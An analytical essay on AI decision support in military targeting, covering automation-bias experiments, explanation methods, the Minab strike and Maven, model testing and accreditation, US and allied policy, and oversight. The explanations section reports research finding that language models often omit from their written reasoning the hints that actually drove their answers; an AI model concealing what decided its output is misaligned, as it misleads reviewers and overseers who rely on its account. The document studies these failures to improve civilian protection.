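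In the same study, cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, but in only 4.6 per cent when they read that it was still being tested. It made little difference to them whether the adviser was an AI or a person. Members of the public barely reacted to the information about testing. If officers behave like these cadets, showing a model's test record next to its score on a targeting screen could change their decisions, probably for the better.

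The experiment does not show that West Point's training is why the cadets did better than the public. The cadets were volunteers, knew more about AI, and were better at the task from the start, getting 77 per cent correct in practice rounds. The public got 52 per cent, hardly better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. The cadets still did better after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and AI knowledge, but the two groups were also tested three years apart, and the public gained experience with AI in that time.

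Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky came closer to real targeting in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. They built a replica of a military targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from software, especially if many civilians were likely to die. The gap disappeared when participants saw more detailed information, and the researchers found no automation bias.

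This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers approve whatever a computer suggests, but Shereshevsky describes a difference in how often people approved targets, not in how often they were right. If the software is less reliable than the officers, people should approve fewer of its targets. Likewise, the extra detail helped only if the additional strikes people approved were justified. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) asks whether the personnel were more careful because researchers were watching. Shereshevsky notes that this is a single study with clear limitations.

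In 2024, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 trainee officers in Australia short films in which a stranger approached friendly troops (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). The trainees had to decide whether to shoot him with a simulated gun. Some films carried labels like those of a computer-vision system, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to the trainees' decisions. In one set of films, trainees made many more wrong decisions when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle, and correct labels did not noticeably help.

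Dobos and colleagues had warned the trainees that the labels could be wrong, which may explain why the trainees ignored them. With 81 trainees, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect. But the trainees could see the stranger's hands, which gave them another reason to rely on their own judgment.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked participants to tell enemy fighters from civilians under uncertainty and had a robot disagree with them at random. Participants reversed their judgements in response, although the robot's opinion contained no information.

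These results are consistent with people relying on a machine mainly when they cannot check its answer. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found a similar pattern outside the military. Nine of the studies it collected found automation bias and four did not. The evidence was much weaker where experts did tasks from their own work. Many of the studies that found a strong bias used paid online workers, who benefit from finishing quickly.

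Reviewers of target nominations are experts, but they often cannot see the raw evidence. The Australian result is probably the better guide for a tank in a clear photograph, while Holbrook and colleagues' result may fit better when a claim that a man belongs to an armed group depends on intercepts held in another compartment.

Officers' stated opinions also suggest caution more than blind trust. For *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), Lushenko asked senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 to rate imaginary military AI systems. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems, 0.59 for moderately precise ones, and 0.47 for those that put the most civilians at risk. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military ethical dilemmas, participants questioned a robot adviser's moral understanding, and none described following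 it blindly. Such answers are weak evidence of what people do at the end of a long shift, because a person can sincerely distrust AI and still click "approve".

The experiments were also short. Each cadet judged ten aircraft and each Australian trainee judged 12 films, whereas each of the 20 reviewers in the example would see 50 nominations a day for weeks. If 99 per cent of those were correct, a reviewer would see a wrong one only every other day on average. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

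A more accurate model can still be worth having if it makes reviewers complacent. Suppose the first version of a system makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 nominations and reviewers catch half of them, so 50 get through. A later version makes ten mistakes in 1,000, but the reviewers have grown complacent and catch only one. Nine then get through, even though the human check has become almost useless.

### What explanations can add

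Designers can try to help reviewers by having the system explain its outputs. For an image, software can highlight the pixels that seem to have influenced the label most. It can also show similar earlier images, such as five that analysts labelled as missile stores. A language model can write out its reasoning.

Highlighted pixels, similar cases and written reasoning can all help a reviewer find crude mistakes. If the highlighted pixels are on the sand around a vehicle and not on the vehicle, the reviewer has reason to doubt the label "tank". An analyst who compares a building with similar cases may notice that all five earlier buildings had blast walls and this one does not. A reviewer may also find from the written reasoning that the model relied on a report from 2019.

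An explanation of a model's output may not match what the model computed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned values inside image models with random numbers. Some popular methods for highlighting the parts of an image that influenced a model still produced very similar pictures, because they were mostly tracing the outlines of objects. Other methods passed the test, so an army would need to know which one its software uses.

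A model's written reasoning can similarly give a sensible account of its answer while leaving out what decided it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested this by adding hints about the answer to test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of the cases in which it had used it, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39 per cent. Both models are now old, and the rates for current ones may differ. In targeting, the omitted item could be a phrase in the commander's question that suggested which answer was wanted.

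An explanation can accurately describe why a model ranked a target highly even when the model's information about the target is wrong. If Maven had ranked the Minab site highly and displayed a database entry for a naval base as the reason, that explanation might have been true. The reviewer would still have needed a recent picture to learn that the entry was wrong.

Evidence on whether explanations improve decisions is mixed. In the Israeli experiment, the extra detail removed the difference between human and AI intelligence, and the researchers say it led to more thoughtful evaluations. According to a reader's comment on Schneier on Security, the detail consisted of three points of source data. This is closer to showing the evidence than to explaining the model, and may be more useful because a reviewer can check a source. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti in which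 the most effective designs prompted users to verify the output themselves. Explanations that were too simple or too demanding could make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI.

### Learning a system's limits as a handler does

Some philosophers argue that people can use opaque tools well without much explanation. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) compares an officer with a military AI system to a handler with a combat dog. The handler cannot read the dog's mind but has trained with it long enough to sense when it is likely to misbehave. In Wood's view, familiarity matters more than transparency, and the handler is clearly responsible for letting the dog off the leash.

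Wood therefore recommends that future handlers be present while engineers train a system, learn what data it uses and see the mistakes it makes. They should also try to trick or break it to learn its limits first-hand. After a mission, they should help find out what went wrong and have a say in any retraining. Wood thinks explanations could help a handler who already knows the system, but warns that they could also create a false sense of security and dull the handler's instincts.

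Wood acknowledges that the comparison has limits. An error in networked software can spread to many units at once, whereas a dog's mistake doesn't spread to other dogs. Handlers also have to learn different warning signs, because a dog may fail when it is frightened and software may fail because of bad training data or enemy jamming. People can also become too attached to a machine. Wood repeats a story about a bomb-disposal soldier who brought a damaged robot to a repair shop in tears and asked the staff to put "Scooby-Doo" back together.

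Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that a commander should normally avoid opaque systems. They treat judgement as a limited resource that fatigue and stress use up. A commander should therefore use an opaque system only if the workload would otherwise exhaust the judgement needed for the most important decisions and no simpler system or colleague can help. Even then, the commander should not use it without understanding its likely mistakes. They also argue that experienced people notice things that no rule anticipates. For example, an officer may hesitate to attack an enemy soldier who is bathing, although the soldier is a lawful target.

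The rule is sensible but hard to apply, because the people who most need rest are often bad at noticing that they need it. It could also lead commanders to hand over work when they are least able to supervise the result. An army could avoid relying on self-assessment by limiting how many nominations one person may review in a shift.

Critics want more than a handler's familiarity with a model. The Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* argues that armed forces should prioritize explainability again, and asks how well the laws of war fit models that even their designers do not understand. A handler's unease may stop a bad strike, but their confidence that everything is fine is a poor justification for killing someone, and nobody else can check it.

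Another objection is that officers may not get the feedback that dog handlers do. A handler sees within seconds whether the dog has found the explosives, but an officer who approves a strike on a warehouse may never learn what was inside. Someone who approves 1,000 targets without finding out which were wrong gains confidence but not necessarily skill.

The approach is harder still with Maven, which has too many users for most of them to sit with engineers while a model is in training. They also have to start again whenever the Pentagon replaces a model, as it did with Claude. A short course, such as the US Army's eight-hour one, might even do some harm. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults in nine countries and found that people with a moderate knowledge of AI changed their answers on its advice more often than people who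 knew less or more. The study compared different people and did not train anyone, so it cannot show that a course would make beginners more likely to follow AI advice, but an army could easily test this.

The handler approach is most convincing for a small number of specialists who work with one system for years. Simulations could supply some of the missing feedback. An Israeli legal article in JUSTICE recommends using them to teach commanders to evaluate a system's behaviour and recognise anomalies, alongside procedures that encourage critical use. A staff could also mix old cases with known answers into the daily queue. With 20 planted cases among 1,000 nominations, each reviewer would see about one a day and learn the result immediately. Supervisors would also learn how many planted errors reviewers approved, which surveys of officers' trust can't measure. The software would have to prevent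 approved test cases from reaching a weapon.

### Searching for civilians around a target

Other aids give the reviewer more information about the place itself. Palantir's Collateral Concern Check searches a circle around a proposed target for schools, hospitals, housing and other places where civilians may be. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes the company's 2025 demonstration of it. The search always includes the no-strike list, and the user chooses the other data sets, the radius and how many times to repeat the check during the targeting process.

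Because the no-strike list can be out of date, Palantir's engineers suggest also checking mobile-phone locations, recent photographs and videos from social media, and reports from journalists and aid workers. Much of this comes as documents and pictures rather than tables, and staff could not review it all themselves in the time available. A related application, Target Workbench, has optional AI that scans such material for signs of civilians. Users confirm or reject each finding before it enters the check.

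This kind of search takes seconds, but it finds only what is in the sources the commander chooses. Suppose a school is missing from the no-strike list but appears on a commercial map. The commander gets a warning only if the search includes the map. Otherwise the result is empty, which means that the chosen sources list nothing inside the circle, but a hurried reader may take it to mean that no civilians are there.

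Phone data can also make an occupied building look empty. During a power cut or an internet shutdown, a crowded shelter may produce no signals. Small children rarely carry phones, so a primary school may look almost deserted. The commander's screen should therefore distinguish "searched and found nothing" from "no usable data".

The search radius also affects how many warnings reviewers receive. A circle with a 200-metre radius covers about 0.13 square kilometres, and one with a 400-metre radius covers four times as much. In a district with 20 protected places per square kilometre, the smaller circle would contain two or three on average and the larger one ten. At 1,000 nominations a day, the larger circle would produce about 10,000 warnings daily, and reviewers would soon stop reading them. A better display would list protected places on the target itself first, since a school inside the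 target is a different problem from a clinic 350 metres away.

People disagree about whether armies would use these tools in a large war. David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations early in the war in Afghanistan, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he welcomes them, but that the main limit there was policy, not technology. Planners told him that in 2015 approval for a target in Syria could take more than 45 days. He would not use the tools in a war with China, where there could be tens of thousands of targets a day and he expects few civilians near the most important ones. An unnamed Pentagon official replied that speed greatly increases the danger to civilians. The official has the better argument about the checks, because an automatic search saves the most human time when there are the most targets. Expectations can also be wrong, and a commander who expected no civilians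 at the Minab naval base would have had no reason to run the search.

### Procedures for the last few minutes

The Cove proposes several procedures that need no new software. Before a strike, the operator would state aloud the recommendation, the score, the name of the model and the source of the data, and the commander would acknowledge each one. Staff would flag a recommendation if the model had recently changed, belonged to an ally or had training data of unknown origin. If the risk to civilians exceeded a set level, a second person would have to agree.

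A lawyer would also ask five questions, including whether the target looks lawful on evidence that does not come from the AI. That question is the most valuable part of the proposal because someone has to look for a separate source to answer it. But a lawyer with only 30 seconds would have six seconds per question. Reading the model's name aloud is of little use to a commander who has never seen its test results. These procedures would work best for planned targets. For urgent ones, a unit could prepare most of the answers in advance.

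A second reviewer is useful only if they work independently of the first. If two reviewers each miss 20 per cent of errors and work separately from different evidence, together they will miss only 4 per cent. If they read the same summary, they may miss almost the same errors, so the second review would double the work but catch few more of them. One reviewer could start from the nomination and the other from recent images of the site with the label hidden.

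*Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* observes that discussion of the legal duty to verify targets has focused on the human operator, and argues for checks at every stage. Checking early also allows more time. An analyst who confirms a building's use a month before a war can wait two days for another agency's reply, and the reviewer on the day then only needs to check that nothing has changed.

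## Testing, accreditation and labelling

A reviewer who knows that a model often mistakes water tanks for missiles can check cylindrical objects more carefully. That knowledge has to come from tests, which are part of assurance, the evidence and procedures that justify trusting a system for a stated use. Armed forces publish a good deal about how they plan to test AI but very little about the results.

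### From requirements to retesting

If an army wanted an image model that finds mobile missile launchers in satellite pictures, a full assurance process would have seven steps. The last column of the table shows typical access, which secrecy can narrow further.

| Step | Evidence it produces | Who can usually read it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Tasks, conditions and acceptable error rates | Programme staff, testers, cleared suppliers |
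| Data checks | Origin of the images, disagreements between labellers | Data staff, testers |
| Tests on held-out secret data | Error rates by object and condition | Government testers; the supplier may get only a score |
| Operational trial | Report on how units performed with the system | Test offices, commanders, sometimes Congress |
| Accreditation | A decision, a stated use and a short summary | Programme staff and, ideally, every user |
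| Monitoring | Logs, rechecked nominations, error reports | The command and the programme office |
| Retesting after updates | Comparison of the old and new versions | Programme staff, testers |

A requirement to "find launchers accurately" is too vague to test. A testable version might be "find 90 per cent of three types of launcher in clear daylight images, with at most one false alarm per 100 square kilometres". Users can also see what this version leaves out, such as snow, darkness and launchers under nets.

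To train and test the model, people label thousands of objects in images by hand. In 2024 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) planned to seek more than $700 million worth of labelling work from companies, according to Breaking Defense's *NGA slates $700M for AI data labeling; launches standard model push* (2024). Frank Whitworth, then the agency's director, told reporters at a Defense Writers Group (2024) meeting that labelling was an additional demand on his analysts' time. He also expected clever adversaries to confound some of the training data, and trusted analysts with decades of experience to notice. A basic check is to have two analysts label the same images separately. If they disagree about 8 per cent of the objects, a model that matches one of them 97 per cent of the time has partly learned that analyst's habits.

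Testers then run the model on held-out images, which the engineers have never seen. If the training set includes one photograph of a launcher and the test set includes another taken a minute later, the model can score well by recognising the place rather than the launcher. Testers can avoid this by holding back whole sites and dates. They should also run the model themselves and replace the images from time to time, because a company that submits 50 versions and keeps the one with the best score has in effect fitted its model to the test images.

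Testers need better evidence than the official record to establish the correct answers in a test. If they had taken the label for the Minab school from the target database, they would have marked a model wrong for recognising it as a school.

Even a good held-out test uses pictures that somebody chose, whereas in an operational trial ordinary units use the system in realistic conditions and other soldiers try to fool it. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) describes a trial by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which eight Marines got past a system that was supposed to recognise Marines. Some turned somersaults, some hid under a cardboard box and one pretended to be a fir tree. A trial of a targeting platform should also cover the records and the staff. For example, testers could plant 50 outdated records in an exercise and count how many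 reach the commander's list.

Accreditation is a formal decision that a system is acceptable for a stated use. The stated use matters because people soon find other uses. At the conference that Harper covered, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, praised operational users who "reconstruct" a process to improve things. Their changes may well improve the process, but they may then be working in a way that nobody has tested.

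Monitoring depends on someone finding out which nominations were wrong and telling the people who can act on it. After the Minab strike, investigators interviewed service members involved in it. Sources told Cohen (*US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*) that Central Command let only a handful of officers see the results, although the results could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes.

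An update can repair one fault and introduce another. Testers can check for this with little effort by running the old and new versions on the same 10,000 images. If the versions disagree about 200, analysts can examine only those to see which version was right more often. This finds new faults quickly but misses the mistakes that both versions make.

Updates are also becoming more frequent. *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (Whitworth, 2025) describes a system called GAMBLER that lets troops train a new image model in the field in hours or days instead of months. A unit could then adapt its model to snow or a new decoy overnight, but would probably not have a good set of test images by morning. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to be able to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release. *Pentagon sets procedures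 for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports on guidance for such work that took effect in September. If AI helps programmers produce new versions faster, testers will have more of them to check.

### What 300 clean checks can show

Suppose analysts pick 300 nominations at random, investigate each one thoroughly and find no errors. The true error rate could still be about 1 per cent. At that rate each nomination has a 99 per cent chance of being right, and the chance that all 300 are right is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. Statisticians commonly use 5 per cent as the cut-off, so the check rules out error rates much above 1 per cent but not lower ones. For *n* checks without an error, the limit is

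1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Sixty clean checks give a limit of about 5 per cent, and 3,000 give 0.1 per cent.

The limit is much weaker for small groups within the sample. If only 15 of the 300 nominations lie near schools, the formula gives a limit of about 18 per cent for them. If one nomination in ten near a school were wrong, analysts who checked 15 would still have a 21 per cent chance of finding no errors (0.9¹⁵). A commander who reads "300 checked, no errors" might therefore have almost no evidence about the places where an error would kill the most children.

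To bring the upper limit on the error rate near schools down to 1 per cent, analysts would need to check about 300 nominations there and find no errors. Random sampling would take 6,000 checks to find that many, so it would be much faster to select only nominations near schools. At two hours per check, ten analysts could finish 300 in six ten-hour days. They would have to report the result separately, because the sample would not represent the whole list.

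The calculation assumes that the analysts can discover the truth and that nothing changes afterwards. An army that rechecked ten random nominations a day and updated the model every month would have at most 300 checks of each version, so the upper limit on that version's error rate could not fall below about 1 per cent. Some old results remain useful after a small update, but the army would need the side-by-side comparison to know how small the update was.

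### The NGA's accreditation scheme

The NGA produces geospatial intelligence (GEOINT) from satellite pictures, maps and similar data. In August 2024 it announced a pilot scheme called Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models (AGAIM). DefenseScoop (2024) described the pilot's aim as a new government standard for assessing how robust and reliable computer-vision models are.

Accreditation under the scheme evaluates "the methodology and robustness of a program's model development and test procedures" (NGA, 2024). An assessor might ask where the images came from, whether the test set was separate and whether the developers tested the model on images taken in bad weather. A team can do well on all of these with a mediocre model, provided it measures the model honestly. Accreditation is therefore good evidence that a developer's test figures are credible, but much weaker evidence that they are high enough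 for a particular mission.

There is an argument for assessing the procedures used to produce models, especially if troops start to train their own. An agency could not examine every model a unit produces overnight, but it could approve the training method and the automatic tests that each new model must pass. It would still have to check from time to time that units followed the method.

At the launch, Whitworth said the agency would expect an accredited model behind any identification that claimed GEOINT levels of certainty, such as "confirmed" or "probable". He would not say whether the government might require accreditation of commercial companies. By May 2025 the NGA had accredited two models, one used in its own Maven programme and one developed by another intelligence organisation. It had also set criteria for a model card, a short standard description of a model. Whitworth promised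 a "swift and repeatable" accreditation process, unlike an "onerous authority-to-operate", the security approval that government software needs to run on official networks.

The scheme seems to have grown in 2026. SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* reports that the agency invited companies to a 90-day "computer vision model accreditation campaign". The article does not use the name AGAIM, but the campaign has the same purpose. Companies that pass could have an advantage in winning contracts, since the government would regard their models as vetted for operational use. The article gives no new total of accredited models.

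The contract advantage should persuade more companies to document their work. It also gives them a reason to do little beyond preparing for the assessment, a common problem with certificates. A fast process is reasonable if units would otherwise use models nobody has assessed, but 90 days may not include a winter, a new theatre or an enemy who has started to use decoys.

The NGA also lacks independence from some of what it assesses. It accredited a model used by its own flagship programme, and it put the scheme under its chief AI officer, Mark Munsell, who also ran the directorate for data and digital innovation. His duties included both recommending new AI projects and governing their use. An internal assessor may know the models better than an outsider would, but this arrangement is not an audit, which requires an examiner who is not responsible for the system.

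Accrediting an image model is also different from accrediting Maven as a whole. AGAIM covers computer vision, but the name Maven covers two related products. NGA Maven analyses images and video, while the Maven Smart System, which Stanley's office runs, combines those detections with many other kinds of data. A language model that AGAIM has never assessed can therefore summarise an accredited model's detection alongside an outdated database entry.

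### The "machine-generated" label

In June 2025 Whitworth announced that the NGA had begun putting the label "machine-generated GEOINT" on products that no person had touched. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reports that such products were already reaching the highest levels of government. Whitworth wanted commanders, the defense secretary and the president to know how a product was made so that they could ask further questions. He suggested that no other US intelligence agency routinely used such a label.

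The label includes a matrix showing which steps were automated, such as interpreting the image or sending out the product. Another program fills in the matrix from information in the product. The NGA would not release a picture of the template or its full text, and Whitworth's description is still the most detailed public account.

Accreditation and the label answer different questions, and a user of a target nomination would want to know several things that neither provides.

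| Question | Accreditation | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developers use sound methods? | Yes, when assessors looked | No |
| Which steps did software perform? | No | Yes |
| How often is the model wrong about this object in this weather? | Only if the model card covers it | No public sign of this |
| Is the underlying record of the site up to date? | No | No |
| Did an expert confirm the result? | No | Only that nobody did, if fully automatic |

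AI may have played a part in a product that carries no label, because an analyst may have glanced at a machine's draft for ten seconds and approved it. Labels can also be lost in copying. If a staff officer copies one sentence from a marked product into a target folder, the words "machine-generated" are left behind unless the software copies them too. A marking on each statement would survive copying better than a frame around the page.

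If commanders respond to test records as the West Point cadets did, the label would be more useful with a line of results, such as "right in 91 per cent of 400 checks on this type of vehicle, none of them in snow".

### Directive 3000.09 and decision support

The best-known US rule on military AI is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets without further action by an operator. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force, and developers must test weapons in realistic conditions.

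Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. It is unclear how often this senior review happens. Breaking Defense cited a Pentagon statement that no system had been required to go through it, though by early 2023 officials had become more ambiguous. The deputy secretary of defense can waive most of the review if the military need is urgent.

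The directive has other gaps. It does not apply to the CIA, which has played an active role in the use of armed drones (Human Rights Watch, 2023). It also leaves out cyber capabilities. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official responsible for the policy, said other policies cover those (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023).

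On an ordinary reading, the directive does not cover AI decision-support systems such as Maven. Maven proposes a target and a person approves it, so the software does not select and engage the target without further intervention. Klare reports that officials describe it as a decision-support program. A school is at just as much risk when a program wrongly recommends it as a target as when an autonomous drone selects it, but the senior review applies only to the drone.

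The boundary is less clear once software connects directly to weapons. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* reports that Palantir representatives told Janes a human can approve a target and the system can then complete the link from sensor to weapon. In trials, a soldier approved and passed on targeting information with a phone or tablet. The chain then resembles what the directive calls a semi-autonomous weapon, which may find, rank and suggest targets as long as an operator chooses among them. The directive's testing rules cover semi-autonomous weapons, but the senior review normally does not.

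CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition should explicitly include software that directs weapons, by covering any agent, in a munition or in command software, that is capable of selecting and engaging targets without further human intervention. This would close part of the gap. If Maven could fire without approval but commanders had switched that function off, the word "capable" might bring it under the directive. A program that only ranks targets would remain outside, although it can determine which 50 buildings an exhausted officer sees. To cover such a program, the rule would have to refer to the software's influence on the choice of target rather than its ability to fire.

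Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also wants clearer definitions. But if every database and map that contributes to a strike counted as a weapon, senior officials would face thousands of reviews and might approve them all without proper scrutiny. A separate testing rule for software that nominates or ranks targets would be simpler and could leave the weapons directive almost unchanged.

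The June 2026 memorandum NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon an opportunity to change this by ordering an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. CSIS notes that the memorandum also requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor outcomes and take corrective action. That requirement applies to the software as well as the weapons. The principle is sensible, but it sets no error rate that a targeting system must meet and no number of cases that testers must check.

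### Who tests, and under what guidance

In December 2024 the Pentagon issued more detailed guidance, Manual 5000.101, on operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and in February 2025 it published a guidebook on testing AI earlier in development. Both come closer to what a decision-support system needs than Directive 3000.09 does, because they apply whether or not the software fires a weapon. However, the guidebook is only advisory, and the manual helps only if a programme has the staff and time to follow it.

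Soon afterwards, in May 2025, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink from 94 staff to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader) and ended its contractor support. Congress had created the office in 1983 to oversee realistic tests of major systems and report on them independently. The Pentagon said the office duplicated other work and that the change would save more than $300 million a year.

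Testing continues after the cut because each armed service has its own test organisation. But those organisations belong to the services that want the new system, while the central office could question a weak plan without answering to the programme's managers. Testing AI also takes more specialist work than many older tests, since the product may change several times a year. With half its staff gone, the central office is more likely to concentrate on aircraft and missiles and read only a summary of the software tests.

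The political pressure was mostly for speed. A report by the Brennan Center quotes Hegseth calling the acquisition of new weapons technology "unacceptably slow". He had a point about some procedures, and keeping an old model that misses half the launchers is dangerous too. Automated tests could save a lot of time, for example by running every new version on thousands of secret images overnight, but they could not replace a week of real staff using the system under pressure.

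### Britain, NATO and Australia

*Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (JSP 936), published in November 2024, is Britain's single policy for AI across its armed forces. It covers advisory software as well as autonomous weapons, so it would apply to a British target-ranking tool even if a person makes the final decision. Each major defence organisation must name a senior officer for responsible AI, and teams must consider ethical, safety and performance risks throughout a system's life. The riskiest projects go to senior officials or ministers.

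Britain's JSP 936 is broader than Directive 3000.09 and has a better emphasis, because it focuses on what could go wrong rather than on whether the software fires the weapon. But it is mainly about process. It does not set a maximum error rate for target nominations, and the test reports for an actual system would normally be secret, so outsiders cannot tell from the policy whether Britain's results are excellent or poor.

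NATO members agreed in 2021 on principles for military AI, under which each application should have "explicit, well-defined use cases" and governments should test it within those uses throughout its life. A NATO board then began work on a certification standard, and the alliance's 2024 strategy called for a shared testing network. These plans became more urgent in March 2025, when NATO bought a version of the Maven Smart System for its operational command.

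Secret test data creates a further problem for alliances, because the country that supplied a model may tell its allies that the model passed but refuse to show them the images or types of target on which it failed. The allies could prepare their own test set and ask for the results. A Norwegian officer would learn more from results on 300 local winter images than from a certificate based on desert tests. Cryptographic methods may eventually help states prove such results without handing over the data or the model.

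Australia's Department of Defence issued its own AI policy in March 2026. In 2021, Australian defence scientists had proposed tools including a checklist, a risk matrix and a plan in which suppliers explain how they will deal with legal and ethical risks. The scientists offered these as a method, not as official policy. Requiring a written plan early lets testers later compare what a supplier promised with what it delivered.

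Ukraine has tested much of its software through use. According to CSIS, its battlefield system Delta began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers made for soldiers in Donbas, and grew one application at a time. Russia is building an equivalent called Svod. Soldiers at the front soon notice when a map puts a tank in the wrong field, but they are less likely to notice that a building 100 kilometres away has become a clinic. User feedback is therefore a poor substitute for planned tests for that kind of error.

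### Central Command's changes after Minab

After the Minab strike, Palantir worked with Central Command and the Pentagon office in charge of Maven to make dozens of changes to the platform, according to The Yeshiva World, which summarises a Bloomberg report from September 2026. The platform can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts decide whether a building has a military or civilian use. The military also added more open-source intelligence to show civilian activity, and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

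These changes address much of what went wrong at Minab. Officials say that Maven still cannot correct the authoritative intelligence databases by itself. The limit is sensible because a false alarm could otherwise relabel a real missile store as a school throughout the system. But a wrong entry therefore remains until its owner changes it, and staff elsewhere may copy it in the meantime.

Flags are useful only if people have to respond to them. The New Arab reports that, before Minab, officials ignored the platform's warnings about old intelligence. It is not publicly known whether a new flag blocks a strike until an analyst resolves it, or whether a commander can dismiss it as before. This probably matters more than how sophisticated the new software is.

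Resolving flags also takes staff. When the war began, the Pentagon's civilian protection programme had fallen from a little under 200 people to about two dozen, according to Defense One (2026). Central Command had said it needed at least nine of its 16 civilian-protection staff and was left with one. If Maven flagged 5 per cent of 1,000 nominations in a day and each flag took half an hour to resolve, the work would take 25 hours, too much for one person but less than three hours each for nine. Targeting analysts could help, though they also had to finish the target list.

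Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, reminded his commanders in a June 2026 memo of their duty to protect civilians. His spokesman called it a "general reminder to the force" (Breaking Defense, *In memo to CENTCOM commanders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians*, 2026). A reminder may encourage an officer to speak up, but it does not show whether the updated checks work.

No test results for the changes are public. Showing that the new version catches Minab would prove little, because the engineers knew the answer. For a better test, testers would take several hundred sites whose use changed over the past 20 years, restore their old database entries, and mix these sites with others that are still military. They would count the changes Maven flags and its false alarms, then give the same flags to staff who had 1,000 other targets to prepare.

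### When one AI checks another

If one AI component of Maven ranks a target and another checks its work for inconsistencies, whether the check adds independent evidence depends mostly on the data the second component uses.

Suppose 1,000 nominations include 20 errors, 15 from outdated database entries and five from an image model misreading a picture. A checker that reads only the target folder might catch four of the misread pictures and one of the outdated entries, leaving 15 errors. A checker that starts with new images and civilian maps, without seeing the existing label, might catch four of the misread pictures and 12 of the outdated entries, leaving four errors. The first checker could therefore do worse than the second even if it used a much more capable model.

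Using a model from another company protects against shared mistakes less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the mistakes of many language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Larger and more accurate models tended to make similar errors even if different companies had built them. The study used ordinary test questions, not questions about targets, but the likely causes of the similar errors, such as similar training data, could also affect military models.

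An army can measure how often a checker misses the errors that the army's own targeting system makes. Suppose a checker misses 10 per cent of wrong nominations in a general test, but 60 per cent of the wrong nominations that the targeting system actually produces. Out of 20 such errors, 12 would get through, rather than the two that the general test would suggest. The second test is the relevant one because the checker will see only nominations that the targeting system has already accepted.

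Central Command's use of open-source intelligence is promising because a school's website does not come from the target database. But the evidence can lose its independence if the software starts with the official label. A language model asked "Is there anything unusual about this naval facility?" may interpret the painted playground as a training area. It would be safer to ask the model what the building is, record its answer, and only then show it the label.

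## Oversight by legislatures, inspectors, courts and suppliers

Central Command has published no results for its revised platform, so outsiders depend on people with a legal right to ask how well it works. In the United States these include congressional committees, federal auditors, inspectors general and judges. Software suppliers may also notice problems, but they often do not know how the military uses their products.

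### The double black box argument

Ashley Deeks, a former government lawyer, made her argument in a 2025 book and explained it in a Lawfare interview (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja (2025), in *The Double Black Box*). Her first premise is that secrecy already weakens outside checks. To hide sensitive intelligence and technology from its adversaries, a government must also hide them from its own citizens. Deeks writes in Just Security's *The Double Black Box* that committees in Congress have thin staffs and limited expertise, and that courts largely defer to the president's officials. Even insiders see only part of what happens, because of the need-to-know rule.

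The second premise is that AI makes officials less able to explain their own decisions. Even the engineers who build a neural network often can't tell why it gave one answer rather than another, and any explanation it produces may be invented. A general could testify honestly that the software ranked a building first without being able to explain the ranking.

Deeks concludes that even overseers with access to secret information will learn less. They will find it harder to judge whether a decision was lawful, competent and made for good reasons, and who was responsible for it. In *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, a review of Deeks's book, Patel (2025) adds that legislators may not know whether officials used AI to produce an important intelligence report. They may therefore not know which incidents to investigate.

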